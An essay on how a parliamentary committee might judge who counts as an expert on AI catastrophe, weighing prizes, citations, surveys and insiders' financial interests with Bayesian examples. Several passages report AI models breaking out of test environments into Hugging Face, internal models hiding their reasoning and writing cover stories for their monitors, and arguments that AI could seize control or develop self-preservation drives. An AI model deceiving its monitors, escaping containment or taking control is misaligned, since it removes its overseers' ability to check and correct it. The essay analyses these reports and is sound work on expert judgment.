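Suppose that a parliamentary committee has to appoint an adviser on AI catastrophe. If recognition makes someone an expert, the committee has to decide whose recognition counts. American courts long relied on something like recognition under the *Frye* rule. They considered whether a witness or a method enjoyed "general acceptance in the particular field", which left the vetting to the professions. Eyal reports that the rule became increasingly hard to defend once courts had to judge technological risks, which cut across fields and set one group of experts against another. In the early 1990s the Supreme Court ruled in *Daubert* that judges should assess for themselves whether a method was testable, had passed peer review and had a known error rate. A committee that asks whom "the field" respects will have the same problem as the courts did under *Frye*,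 because machine learning researchers and AI safety researchers may well recommend different people. If the committee thinks of the adviser as an office-holder, it should at least write the rules of the office, including how to remove someone.

A realist committee would ask each candidate what they have practiced and would then need help judging the answers. The Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* argues that people without technical knowledge can judge experts only by using everyday social judgment about whom to believe. Collins and Evans expect more from interactional experts, who know a specialty well enough to tell its real practitioners from pretenders. Watson suggests relying on experts one already trusts in a closely related domain. The committee could ask its parliament's security staff to question a candidate about AI hacking, and they would probably catch a bluffer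 quickly. They would be much less help on whether a superhuman system would pursue goals nobody gave it, and it isn't obvious who would be better.

If expertise lies in a network, the committee may be wrong to look for an individual expert. It should find out what a candidate could still do after leaving her employer, then pay for the colleagues, computers and access she would need. It could also choose the research questions itself. Eyal describes a French muscular dystrophy association in which parents sit on the governing board and scientists only advise it. Scientists had told these parents for years that they could not help the children until they understood the causes of the disease. The board paid for research on the causes, but also for work on prolonging and improving the children's lives in the meantime. A parliamentary committee could likewise choose to ask which warning signs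 should stop a model's release, and assemble the people and equipment to answer that question. This would cost much more than one adviser's salary and leave reporters with no single expert to call.

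## How much an endorsement shows about the person endorsed

Few parliamentary committees can assemble a network of expertise, so most will look for one person. The candidates will have prizes, university posts, grants and seats on earlier panels. Each of these is a conferral, an act by which a person or body marked the candidate as an expert. Committee members who know little about AI have to decide how much these conferrals show about a candidate's expertise.

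### Five kinds of evidence

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use when two apparent experts disagree:

- the arguments each one gives, and how each answers the other
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by meta-experts (people who judge experts), including the degrees and other credentials they grant
- the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' track records

A novice judging experts on AI catastrophe has no known outcomes to check, which rules out track records and weakens two of the other four kinds of evidence, appraisals by other experts and agreement among experts. Appraisals are weaker because they depend partly on track records. According to Goldman, novices can verify a few experts by their results, as when a mechanic's repairs keep working, and can then reasonably trust the people those experts train or recommend. A medical degree means something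 to a patient partly because other doctors from the same school have cured people. Nobody has verified a first generation of experts on AI catastrophe in this way. Agreement is also weaker evidence, because it counts only if each expert does better than chance, and without outcomes a novice has to assume this.

Novices can still judge experts by their arguments, but this is hard because they can't check much of what experts say. Goldman suggests that they also watch how experts debate. If one expert answers every objection and her opponent answers none, she probably knows more, even if the listener can't assess the answers. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, replies that well-prepared debaters would outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts were skilled debaters too. Even when the better-informed person wins, the audience has mostly seen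 how well she knows the secondary questions.

Evidence about interests is the most usable kind for judging a candidate expert on AI risk, because people can find out who pays the candidate without waiting for a disaster. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found unfavorable conclusions in 38 percent of reports with nonprofit sponsors and 5 percent of those with drug-company sponsors. Such evidence helps a novice decide whom to discount, but a person with no stake in the conclusion may still lack expertise. Novices will also struggle to detect an interest that a whole field shares, such as making its results look solid to funders.

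Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023) point out in *Non experts* that Goldman doesn't explain in detail how to combine the five kinds of evidence. Giving each kind points and adding them up would be risky, because the kinds overlap. Goldman himself treats a credential as a form of agreement, since examiners pass people who have mastered the methods and accept the facts that the examiners think fundamental. An official who gives a candidate one point for her doctorate, one for her supporters and one for her high ratings may be counting the same group's opinion three times.

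### How scientists grant authority

Scientists can judge a colleague using their own knowledge of the subject, which the philosopher Philip Kitcher, whose account Goldman summarizes, calls calibration. In direct calibration, a scientist compares a colleague's claims with her own opinions. In indirect calibration, she judges him by the opinions of other scientists whom she has already checked against her own. Authority gained this way is earned, because it rests on claims that a colleague has tested. Degrees, professional accreditation and work experience give what Kitcher calls unearned authority. The holder may have worked hard for a degree, but a colleague who defers to it hasn't tested anything the holder said.

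Scientists use unearned authority because checking everything would take too long. In *Do We See Through a Social Microscope?*, Allchin (1999) describes how people remote from a field, who don't know its members' past performance, look at where those members trained and who employs them. They assume that credible researchers usually pass on their skills and that prestigious institutions manage to hire credible people. Either assumption can be wrong in a particular case.

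Both kinds of calibration start from the judge's own opinions. Experiments have corrected many of those opinions in laboratory sciences, but no outcome has done so for AI catastrophe. A researcher who expects disaster will therefore judge that other worried researchers are usually right, and a skeptic will judge the same of other skeptics. Each can then extend authority to the people those researchers trust. The field could end up with two groups whose members vouch for one another and give the other group little credit, and a novice would see eminent people in both.

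### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes's rule puts a number on what an endorsement adds. It uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 4,000 people present themselves as experts on AI catastrophe and 400 of them are competent. An academy endorses 30 percent of the competent people and 5 percent of the rest, which comes to 120 competent people and 180 others. An endorsed person therefore has a 40 percent chance of being competent, up from 10 percent before the endorsement. The likelihood ratio gives the same result: it is 30 ÷ 5 = 6, so the endorsement raises the odds of competence from 1:9 to 6:9.

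If an academy is six times likelier to endorse a competent candidate than an incompetent one, but incompetent candidates outnumber competent ones nine to one, an endorsed candidate has a 40 percent chance of being competent. If only one candidate in a hundred were competent, the same endorsement would raise the probability from 1 percent to about 6 percent.

Suppose a foundation also endorses people, at the same two rates. If it judges independently, it picks 36 of the 120 competent people on the academy's list and 9 of the other 180, so 80 percent of the people with both endorsements (36 of 45) are competent. If it instead copies the academy's decision 80 percent of the time and judges independently otherwise, it endorses 86 percent of the competent people on the list (80 percent by copying, plus 30 percent of the remaining 20) and 81 percent of the others. Its endorsement then has a likelihood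 ratio of 86 ÷ 81, or about 1.06, and barely raises the probability that someone on the list is competent.

| What the committee learns about a candidate | Likelihood ratio of the latest fact | Probability that the candidate is competent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | 10% |
| The academy endorses her | 6 | 40% |
| The academy endorses her, and so does an independent foundation | 6 | 80% |
| The academy endorses her, and so does a foundation that copies 80% of the time | 1.06 | 41% |
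| The academy endorses her, but the copying foundation does not | 0.74 | 33% |
| The academy does not endorse her | 0.74 | 8% |

About thirty copying foundations, each deciding separately when to copy, would add as much evidence as one independent foundation. A copying foundation's refusal is more informative than its approval, because it turns down someone on the academy's list only when it has judged for itself. Such a refusal counts for as much as an independent body's. The lack of an endorsement from the academy shows little, because the academy passes over 280 of the 400 competent people.

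### Whether followers add anything

Goldman uses the same rule to show that a follower's agreement sometimes adds no evidence. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A follower's agreement supports the guru's view only if she is more likely to agree with him when he is right than when he is wrong. A blind follower is certain to agree in both cases, so her agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. The ratio is also 1 for a follower who agrees with the guru only 80 percent of the time, or 40 percent, if she does so equally often whether he is right or wrong.

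A second expert's agreement adds weight if she can notice the first one's mistakes. She may have run her own experiment, or she may have listened to his reasons, thought of objections he had missed and found that they failed. Goldman concludes that a larger group doesn't automatically outweigh a smaller one. Even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, he wouldn't tell a novice to side with the creationists.

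Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, accepts that siding with the view more people hold is often a bad idea, but denies that opinions that depend on someone else's never add evidence. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, illustrate his point with weather forecasts. In their example, several sensible people believe whatever one meteorologist forecasts because they know how her past forecasts turned out. They may be good judges of meteorologists even if they are poor at forecasting themselves, in which case their trust is evidence that she deserves it.

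Another invented example makes the reply clearer. A listener thinks rain and no rain are equally likely. He also thinks a certain meteorologist is equally likely to be good, meaning right 90 percent of the time, or useless, meaning right half the time. When she forecasts rain, he should put the chance of rain at 70 percent. Then he learns that his neighbor, who follows good forecasters four times as often as useless ones, has decided to follow her. The chance that she is good rises to 80 percent and the chance of rain to 82 percent, although the neighbor has no evidence of his own about the weather. Goldman's mathematics still holds, but his condition for a worthless follower isn't met, because a correct forecast is more likely to have come from a good forecaster, whom the neighbor is more likely to follow.

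In *What to Believe Now*, a review of Coady's later book, Alexandra (2014) finds the reply persuasive for climate science. Even if most climate scientists had taken their belief in man-made warming from a few colleagues, they would know which colleagues to trust, so a layperson could still reasonably side with the majority.

Much of the disagreement goes away if one asks, as Barnett does in *Belief Dependence*, whether an observer could have predicted that the two people would agree. In his example, Chad copies Beth's answer in a logic exam, but only after deciding that she is good at logic. An observer who sees him copy her learns something about Beth, unless the observer already knew that Chad thought she was good at logic.

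Barnett's test also covers people who never copied anyone. He imagines millions of people who tell the sex of a chicken by its strut, while one woman, Dawn, goes by its head movements. Both methods are right 90 percent of the time, and nobody misapplies them. If the millions judge a chicken male and Dawn judges it female, the chicken is equally likely to be either, because the millions all use the same method and were bound to agree. Similarly, two award juries that both rely on citation counts could pick the same winner without having met, and the later award would show very little more about the winner.

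Contact between experts can be useful, though. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, describes two experts who explain their reasoning to each other and so rule out a possibility that neither could have ruled out alone. So a committee should worry more about a jury that adopts another's verdict without hearing the reasons than about juries that talk to each other.

Coady's reply is weaker for AI catastrophe than for the weather. The neighbor can judge meteorologists because he has seen whether their forecasts were right. A foundation that copies an academy's choice of AI risk experts has seen no outcomes that would show whether the academy chooses well. If it knows other useful things, such as how carefully the academy's members read a candidate's work, its decision to copy them is still some evidence of the candidate's expertise.

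### Four questions about a conferrer

The numbers in the academy example depend on facts about the conferrer that a committee can ask about.

An endorsement is evidence of competence only if the endorser saw something that tends to differ between competent and incompetent people. For example, a manager who watched a candidate investigate a break-in by an AI model has seen how well she investigates break-ins. Nobody has watched a candidate correctly foresee an AI catastrophe, so anyone who endorses that ability must be relying on something else, perhaps the candidate's essays.

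An endorsement is weaker evidence of competence when the endorser also selects for other things. Suppose the academy decides half its cases on fame alone, and 10 percent of competent people and 10 percent of incompetent people are famous. It now endorses 20 percent of the competent people and 7.5 percent of the rest, so its endorsement raises the probability of competence to only 23 percent instead of 40. Endorsers often have good reasons to select for other things. A panel may need members from several countries, and a broadcaster needs guests who can explain an idea in a minute. This becomes a problem when someone later treats the invitation as a judgment of competence.

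Someone who endorses an expert may be copying several earlier endorsements at once. In another of Barnett's examples, a student asks three friends who work independently and adopts the most popular answer. She may be more reliable than any one of them, but anyone who has already seen their answers learns nothing from hers. An editor who compiles a list of leading AI thinkers from existing lists may produce the best list available, but a reader who already knows those lists should give it no extra weight. Copying is also one source of cumulative advantage, in which recognized people gain further recognition more easily than their unrecognized equals.

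An endorser who would lose something by being wrong has a reason to look closely at the person endorsed. People who pass on workplace rumors have a similar reason to be careful. Alexandra cites research showing that these rumors tend to be accurate and to become more accurate over time, and points out that they often matter to the people who hear them and that anyone who passes on false ones risks a reputation for unreliability. But if a foundation suffers only when people criticize its choice, its safest course is to copy the academy, since few will blame it for endorsing someone whom everybody endorses. Mistakes about who understands AI catastrophe may never come to light, so fear of criticism may be the main pressure on the foundation.

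### Ranking endorsements without exact values

A novice can't know that an academy endorses 30 percent of competent candidates, because they would first have to know who is competent. Levy doubts that novices can judge whether experts are independent. Scientists routinely and properly rely on one another. A biologist accepts evolutionary theory partly on trust, and co-authors often can't repeat each other's work. How much reliance is too much varies by field, and it takes a specialist to know. Climate contrarians exploit this when they dismiss the consensus as groupthink. Levy concludes that novices can use criteria like Goldman's only to extend the trust they already have to new people, so those who start by trusting the wrong people will go on doing so.

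Elizabeth Anderson is more hopeful. According to Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo, she argues that laypeople with internet access and basic research skills can reliably judge whom to believe about climate change, for example by finding out that denialists evade peer review.

With a rough idea of how often an endorser copies others, a committee can set an upper limit on how much the endorsement shows, even without knowing how good the endorser's own judgment is. A foundation that copies the academy 80 percent of the time endorses at least 80 percent of the incompetent people on the academy's list, so its endorsement has a likelihood ratio of at most 100 ÷ 80, or 1.25, even if its own judgment is perfect. If the academy's endorsement has brought the probability that a candidate is competent to 40 percent, the foundation's endorsement can raise it to about 45 percent at most.

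Often the committee only has to rank two endorsements. One candidate might have a reference from an engineer who worked beside her for two years and will have to work with her again. Another might be on a list compiled by magazine editors who drew on earlier lists and never met him. The engineer saw more of the candidate's work, judged it for herself, and has more to lose if she is wrong. Unless the engineer was doing a friend a favor, her endorsement is stronger evidence of skill at that work, and the committee can conclude this without knowing the likelihood ratio of either endorsement.

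The committee can also check most of the facts it needs to judge whether endorsements are independent. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if only experts can assess it and exoteric if outsiders can. Whether an AI system would acquire goals that nobody gave it is esoteric, but whether a jury interviewed the candidates or took its nominations from last year's winners is usually exoteric. Levy is right that a novice must still trust somebody, if only the reporter who describes the jury's procedure, but people have far more practice at judging reporters than at judging theories of machine behavior. The committee should ask for the same kind of evidence when someone alleges groupthink. Such allegations are easy to make and should count for little until somebody can show who copied whom.

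The four questions don't always show which of two endorsements is worth more. For example, a frontier company may have watched a researcher work for years, but it also gains if the public trusts her, while a jury with no stake may have seen only her published papers. In such a case, the committee could ask for the work that the company saw and pay someone with no stake to read it.

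## Awards, citations and survey samples as signs of expertise on AI risk

Several of the best-known commentators on AI catastrophe have won the highest awards in science. Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis, who heads the frontier company Google DeepMind, each won a share of a Nobel Prize in 2024. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science. Specialists chose the winners and would have been embarrassed by a bad choice, so these prizes are excellent evidence of the competence the juries assessed, but a committee looking for an adviser on catastrophe has to find out what that competence was.

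### What the juries assessed

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) gives the Turing Award for work "of lasting and major technical importance to the computer field", according to VentureBeat's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, and Yoshua Bengio honored with the Turing Award*. The citation, in ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award* (2019), credits Hinton, LeCun and Bengio with "conceptual and engineering breakthroughs" in deep neural networks, which are many layers of simple connected units that learn from examples. DFKI's *Fathers of the Deep Learning Revolution Receive ACM A.M. Turing Award* reprints ACM's list of their achievements. All of them are technical, starting with Hinton's work on backpropagation, a way of finding how much each connection in a network contributed to an error. In 2019 Hinton and Bengio had not yet begun the public warnings many people now know them for,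 so ACM can hardly have been endorsing those warnings.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) gave the physics prize to Hinton and John Hopfield for discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with neural networks. Hinton's contribution was the Boltzmann machine, a network that learns what is typical of its examples and can then produce new ones. The academy gave half the chemistry prize to Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper for AlphaFold2, an AI model that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Biologists can check such a prediction against a shape measured in a laboratory, but there is no comparable measurement for checking a forecast of human extinction.

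The physics committee's chair, Ellen Moons, did mention worries about AI. TRT World quotes her as saying that the technology's "rapid development has also raised concerns about our future", and Billings, in Scientific American, quotes her on humanity's shared responsibility to use it safely and ethically. Hinton had been warning the public since 2023, so the committee could have endorsed his view of the danger. Moons's remarks don't endorse it, and LeCun could have made them too.

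### Three laureates with one award

LeCun is by far the least worried of the three Turing laureates. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that he has "zero concerns" about the break-ins of summer 2026 and isn't worried at all that AI will wipe out humanity. He blames the incidents on leaky test environments and calls them "totally preventable". In Seoul on October 12, according to a Korean news report, 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he said that today's AI is not clever enough to control humanity and that, outside mathematics and software, it only replays knowledge people have already accumulated. He expects progress to come gradually and in many separate areas, so he rules out the sudden arrival of a superhuman AI. He thinks that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets.

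Hinton's main worry is about subgoals, the intermediate aims an AI works out for itself from its goal. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, recounts Hinton's example of an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent one might conclude that it should get rid of people. A smarter one would realize that nobody meant that, but Hinton thinks it might still take control from humans because that is an effective way to get things done. Hinton wants independent evaluators to test models for the government, and compares good regulation to a car's steering wheel, not its brakes. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, reports that in November he was still warning that "alien beings" could threaten mankind.

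In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, given in September 2026, Bengio said the dangers of AI are "real and imminent", though he granted that the future is uncertain and debated. He named three threats: misuse by people such as terrorists, concentration of power, and loss of control over AI. He wants developers to prove to independent experts that a system is safe to train, and later that it is safe to deploy. But he is confident that researchers can build AI that stays under human control, and he has founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to do it.

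Hinton and LeCun give similar accounts of what happened at Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's agents broke into in July. LeCun says the agents did exactly what people had asked. Hinton says today's systems give priority to whatever goal they have been given. LeCun concludes that engineers should build better containment, while Hinton thinks a far more intelligent system with the same priorities would take control anyway. They disagree about whether ordinary engineering will keep up with the systems it has to contain, a question no prize jury has ever examined. LeCun's claim that AI replays old knowledge already looks weak, because Ma notes that Anthropic's Claude recently helped to discover an enzyme system resembling the gene-editing tool CRISPR. But an AI can make discoveries without being able to escape control, so this doesn't refute LeCun's main claim.

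Two of the three laureates are deeply worried, but that majority may be no stronger evidence than one worried laureate would be. Suppose a committee starts out undecided, and each laureate independently has a 60 percent chance of being right about whether the danger is serious. The odds that it is serious are then 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 to 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 1.5 to 1, which is a probability of 60 percent. LeCun's opinion cancels out one of the other two, so the result is the same as for one worried laureate. The majority is probably weaker evidence than that, because the three aren't independent. LeCun did postdoctoral work under Hinton and later worked with Bengio at Bell Labs, and all three greatly influenced one another, according to the DFKI text. The 60 percent figure is also invented, and if the true figure is 50 percent, their opinions provide no evidence either way.

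Bengio has held both views since winning the award. In an essay for the newsletter Transformer, Bengio (2026) writes that he used to minimize colleagues' warnings and fell into "motivated reasoning", believing what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 changed his mind. Anyone who deferred to him because of his Turing Award in both 2020 and 2024 would have had to reverse their opinion. His account gives some reason to suspect that other pioneers play down the dangers of their own work. A skeptic can answer that Bengio now has a motive too, since Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to his nonprofit, LawZero.

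### Citation counts

CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* introduces Bengio as the most cited scientist alive. Researchers cite a paper on training neural networks mostly because they use its method or build on it. A high citation count therefore shows influence on how people do research, including thousands of people who have never thought about human extinction.

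Other measures of eminence favor people with different views. *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), an interview for the newspaper Libération, reports that the journal Science described Jordan, a machine learning pioneer, as "the most influential computer scientist". Jordan regards superintelligence as a science-fiction term and thinks it very harmful that the subject now dominates public debate. So a committee would hire someone who thinks the danger is imminent if it went by citations, but someone who thinks the discussion is far-fetched if it went by Science's description.

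Jordan also argues that many of the worried young people at AI companies aren't really engineers, but come from philosophy or the humanities and have never worked where people build real products with discipline. That may be true of some, but it doesn't apply to Hinton or Bengio. If experience building AI qualifies someone to dismiss the danger, it should also qualify these two to warn of it.

### Who counts as an expert in a survey

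Surveying hundreds of people avoids relying on a few celebrities, but the organizers still confer expert status when they choose whom to invite. The research group AI Impacts surveys people who have published in leading machine learning conferences and journals. For its 2025 report on AI, the Pew Research Center surveyed US residents who had been authors or presenters at AI conferences. The Forecasting Research Institute has recruited a standing panel of computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy specialists to answer forecasting questions repeatedly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, sought people who work on AI's harms. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey by Severin Field, mostly sought people who work on machine learning.

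| Survey | Who counted as an expert | How the researchers found them | How many answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Authors at six leading machine learning venues | Email to the authors | 2,778, about 15% of those reached |
| Pew, 2025 | US-based authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences | Conference programs | 1,013 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | People of standing in computing, economics, industry or policy | Invitation to a long-running panel | More than 300 |
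| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | People with two years in a relevant job or three substantive works on AI risk and governance | Invitations, nominations by participants, a public sign-up form, professional networks | 272 |
| *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* | People with a year of machine learning work or one accepted paper | Email, mostly to conference authors | 111, about 10% of those emailed |

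The AI Impacts survey gives equal weight to researchers who have never considered catastrophe and those who have studied it for a decade. The 2026 study's entry rule errs the other way by excluding most machine learning researchers who looked at AI risk, concluded there was nothing to worry about and went back to their own work. Neither survey's respondents are obviously the right people to ask, and a newspaper can call either group "AI experts".

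The average answer in Field's survey depended heavily on the mix of respondents. They rated the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry staff 3.57. The overall average was 3.13, slightly on the side of agreement, but only about one respondent in eleven was a safety researcher. If the sample had been half safety researchers and half academics, with the same average in each group, the overall average would have been 2.42, on the side of disagreement.

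People who don't answer can matter even more. Field reports that roughly 40 percent of AI Impacts' respondents put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10 percent. If 15 percent of the people contacted answered, these respondents make up 6 percent of everyone contacted. The true share of everyone contacted who hold this view could therefore be anywhere from 6 percent, if no nonrespondents agree, to 91 percent, if they all do. Both extremes are very unlikely, but a larger sample wouldn't narrow the range unless a larger share of people replied.

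The 2026 study used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. It ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 participants completed all three. Its organizers could track two of their four recruitment channels. They invited 826 people through those two, and 163 (20 percent) answered. They concede that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than other experts. Many participants are also listed as co-authors, so they gained a publication on AI risk as well as a place on an expert panel.

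Participants also decided for themselves which of 24 kinds of risk they were expert in, and they estimated severity only for those. They gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, and they gave AI with dangerous capabilities a 21.5 percent chance. But the study defined a catastrophe as at least about a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or an equivalent harm to society, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify if its losses were large enough. Overreliance on AI ranked twentieth for severity among people who claimed expertise in it, but eighth when all participants could choose their top three concerns from the whole list. The two questions differ, so the gap may not be due only to who answered.

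### Field's survey of AI experts

Field worked on the survey as a fellow of a Cambridge program, ERA:AI, and emailed it to 1,090 people. Most had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and about 100 were doctoral students. Of the 111 respondents, about two-thirds were academics, a sixth worked in industry, and only about ten were safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from the program's other fellows.

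Respondents first rated how well they knew four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety. They then rated nine statements that Field had drawn from objections to AI safety in 42 earlier interviews with AI experts. Next, they were asked to read one of four passages, chosen at random, and rate the statements again, but only 87 people continued past the reading. Three passages were warnings about technology, and the fourth, for comparison, was an ordinary news article about AI that didn't mention extinction.

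The answers formed two clusters. In the first, which Field calls the view of AI as a controllable tool, people saw future AI as having no goals of its own. They also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that humans can always switch off a misbehaving system. In the second, the view of AI as an uncontrollable agent, people expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The clusters overlap a good deal. About 77 percent agreed that researchers should be concerned and 43 percent that the risks are overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

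Field's best-known result is that 63 percent of respondents didn't know about instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with different goals would seek some of the same means, such as avoiding shutdown. Hinton makes the same argument about subgoals without using the term. The 63 percent include people who had heard only the name. Another 16 percent knew a little about the idea, and 21 percent knew it fairly well or better. The abstract says that only 21 percent "had heard of" it, which understates how many had.

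Two of Field's other results make the 63 percent figure less surprising. About 43 percent knew equally little about empirical risk minimization, a basic idea in machine learning theory (a program learns by reducing its average error on examples). Many working researchers therefore don't know the names of ideas in their own field. And 51 percent expected self-preservation drives to emerge in advanced AI, which means that at least 14 percent of respondents accepted a large part of the argument without knowing its name.

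### Does unfamiliarity make people skeptical?

Field suggests that some skepticism may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from disagreeing with it. Respondents who knew about scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, were less likely to think that people can always turn AI off (15 percent, against 41 percent of the others). But only about 25 respondents knew about it, so 15 percent is about four people. Respondents who knew about instrumental convergence were also less likely to think the risks overstated. Field concludes that the link between unfamiliarity and lower concern is strong, but this correlation was −0.23, which means each answer accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in the other.

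The same correlation would appear if worry leads people to study the field. Safety researchers know the terms because they use them at work, and many presumably chose that work because they were worried. The ten or so in Field's sample differ so much from everyone else that they could produce much of this small correlation on their own. Beliefs about timing could also explain it, since someone who thinks human-level AI is a century away has little reason to worry or read about it. Checking whether the correlation holds among academics alone would be a good start.

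The reading passages offer a more direct test because respondents were assigned to them at random. If ignorance causes skepticism, reading the warnings should have reduced skepticism. Respondents became slightly more concerned on average, but by too little to rule out chance. This is only weak evidence against Field's suggestion, because each passage took under five minutes to read and had only about 22 readers, so only a large effect would have been detectable.

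Bengio's history fits the rival explanation better. He had heard his colleagues' arguments and minimized them, and he made AI risk his life's work only after a product shocked him. LeCun has heard the arguments too, since he spends his interviews answering them. But these are two of the most famous people in the field, and their colleagues have pressed the arguments on them for years. A typical conference author may never have heard the arguments, and Field could be right about many such people. Testing this would require assigning students at random to a full course on AI safety and asking for their views some months later.

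### What builders of AI can and can't judge

People who have trained AI models know from experience how models go wrong. They have seen a system pass a test without doing the task, and they know that training which appears to remove a behavior may only hide it. They can also reject bad arguments from either side, such as the idea that engineers write a model's goals into it line by line. The organizers of the 2026 Delphi study chose specialists over proven forecasters for a similar reason, since telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that general forecasters lack.

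Much of this knowledge is narrow, however. Field quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who points out that most AI researchers are experts in one branch, such as computer vision, and that a software developer isn't necessarily an expert on cybersecurity. Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99 percent, so an argument that discounts skeptical researchers helps his case. But the break-ins of 2026 support him on this point, because the developers of the world's most capable models had failed to build a secure place to test them. LeCun told Forlini that many AI labs lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity, and an OpenAI safety researcher had made the same complaint that week. LeCun offers this as a reason for calm, since better engineers could have prevented the incidents, but it is also a reason to doubt that the companies will prevent the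 next ones.

Forecasting what a technology will do to society is a further skill, and eminent builders can be bad at it. Hinton, for example, wrongly predicted that AI would soon outdo radiologists. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* warns that its participants are risk specialists without track records of accurate prediction. It adds that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters (people with unusually good results in forecasting contests), as in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. This gap doesn't show which group is right about AI catastrophe, because specialists may see a danger that good general forecasters miss.

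A builder's knowledge probably applies better to a future system the more that system resembles the ones she has built. Field cites the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who contrasts an engineering approach, which starts from problems in existing systems, with a philosophical one, which uses thought experiments to reason about very advanced systems. Experience of building mostly helps with the first. A Turing Award winner could judge very well whether a proposed safeguard is likely to work on next year's models, but her judgment would be much less reliable for systems that work in ways nobody has yet invented.

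## Company leaders and staff as authorities on the risks of their own products

The staff of frontier companies work with newer AI systems than anyone else, so they are better placed than most builders to judge the next ones. But their employers pay them and often give them shares, so a committee that calls one of them as a witness has to weigh that person's knowledge against their financial interest.

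### What insiders can see

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its staff relied on a model the public had never used. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff used it heavily for coding and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it. Outsiders who judged AI by the products on sale were therefore assessing older systems. Insiders also read transcripts of failed tests and usually hear about incidents first.

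*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) gives the fullest account of how staff view this evidence. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the two companies' internal debates. They said that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released, and that these models had become difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote a cover story to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others say the companies should stop training new models entirely.

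An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. Anthropic had already delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security. As Mills quotes them, neither spokesperson disputes the staff's account of the tests.

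The reports of hidden reasoning deserve the most weight, because no outsider could have made them. It is much less clear how many employees share the fears. Two dozen people are a small fraction of the thousands who work at the two companies, and those who discuss safety with a reporter are probably more worried than those who don't. A test in which a model deceives its monitors also doesn't show whether people could contain the damage, so employees who watched it still have to judge that for themselves.

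Fortune (2026) quotes a researcher named Marks as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior people may worry more because they see more. But Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety and hired people who shared their concerns, so its most senior staff may have been the most worried before they saw any of these models. A committee could separate the two explanations by asking each witness when they became worried and which result changed their mind. Mills's report that recent breakthroughs shocked researchers slightly supports the first explanation, since hiring can't explain a shock. But the researchers were shocked by how capable the models had become, which is only part of the case for expecting a catastrophe.

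### Which way each interest pushes

Shares in a frontier company lose value if a government stops it from releasing models, so equity gives leaders and staff a reason to reassure the public about risk. Equity also makes criticism expensive. In 2024 Vox reported that under OpenAI's exit papers, departing staff could lose shares they had already earned if they criticized the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report.

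Fundraising encourages companies to warn about what their models can do, but discourages them from warning that the models may not follow instructions. An investor may be pleased to hear that a model can find flaws in any bank's software, because somebody will pay for that, but won't want to hear that the model ignores instructions. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic trying to convince Wall Street that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models posed no unacceptable risk.

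Regulation can give the leaders of a large AI company a reason to warn about the risks of their products, because expensive safety tests burden a small rival more than a company that already employs hundreds of testers. But they have a reason not to warn when a proposed rule would restrict their own models first, so a listener needs to know which rule the speaker supports.

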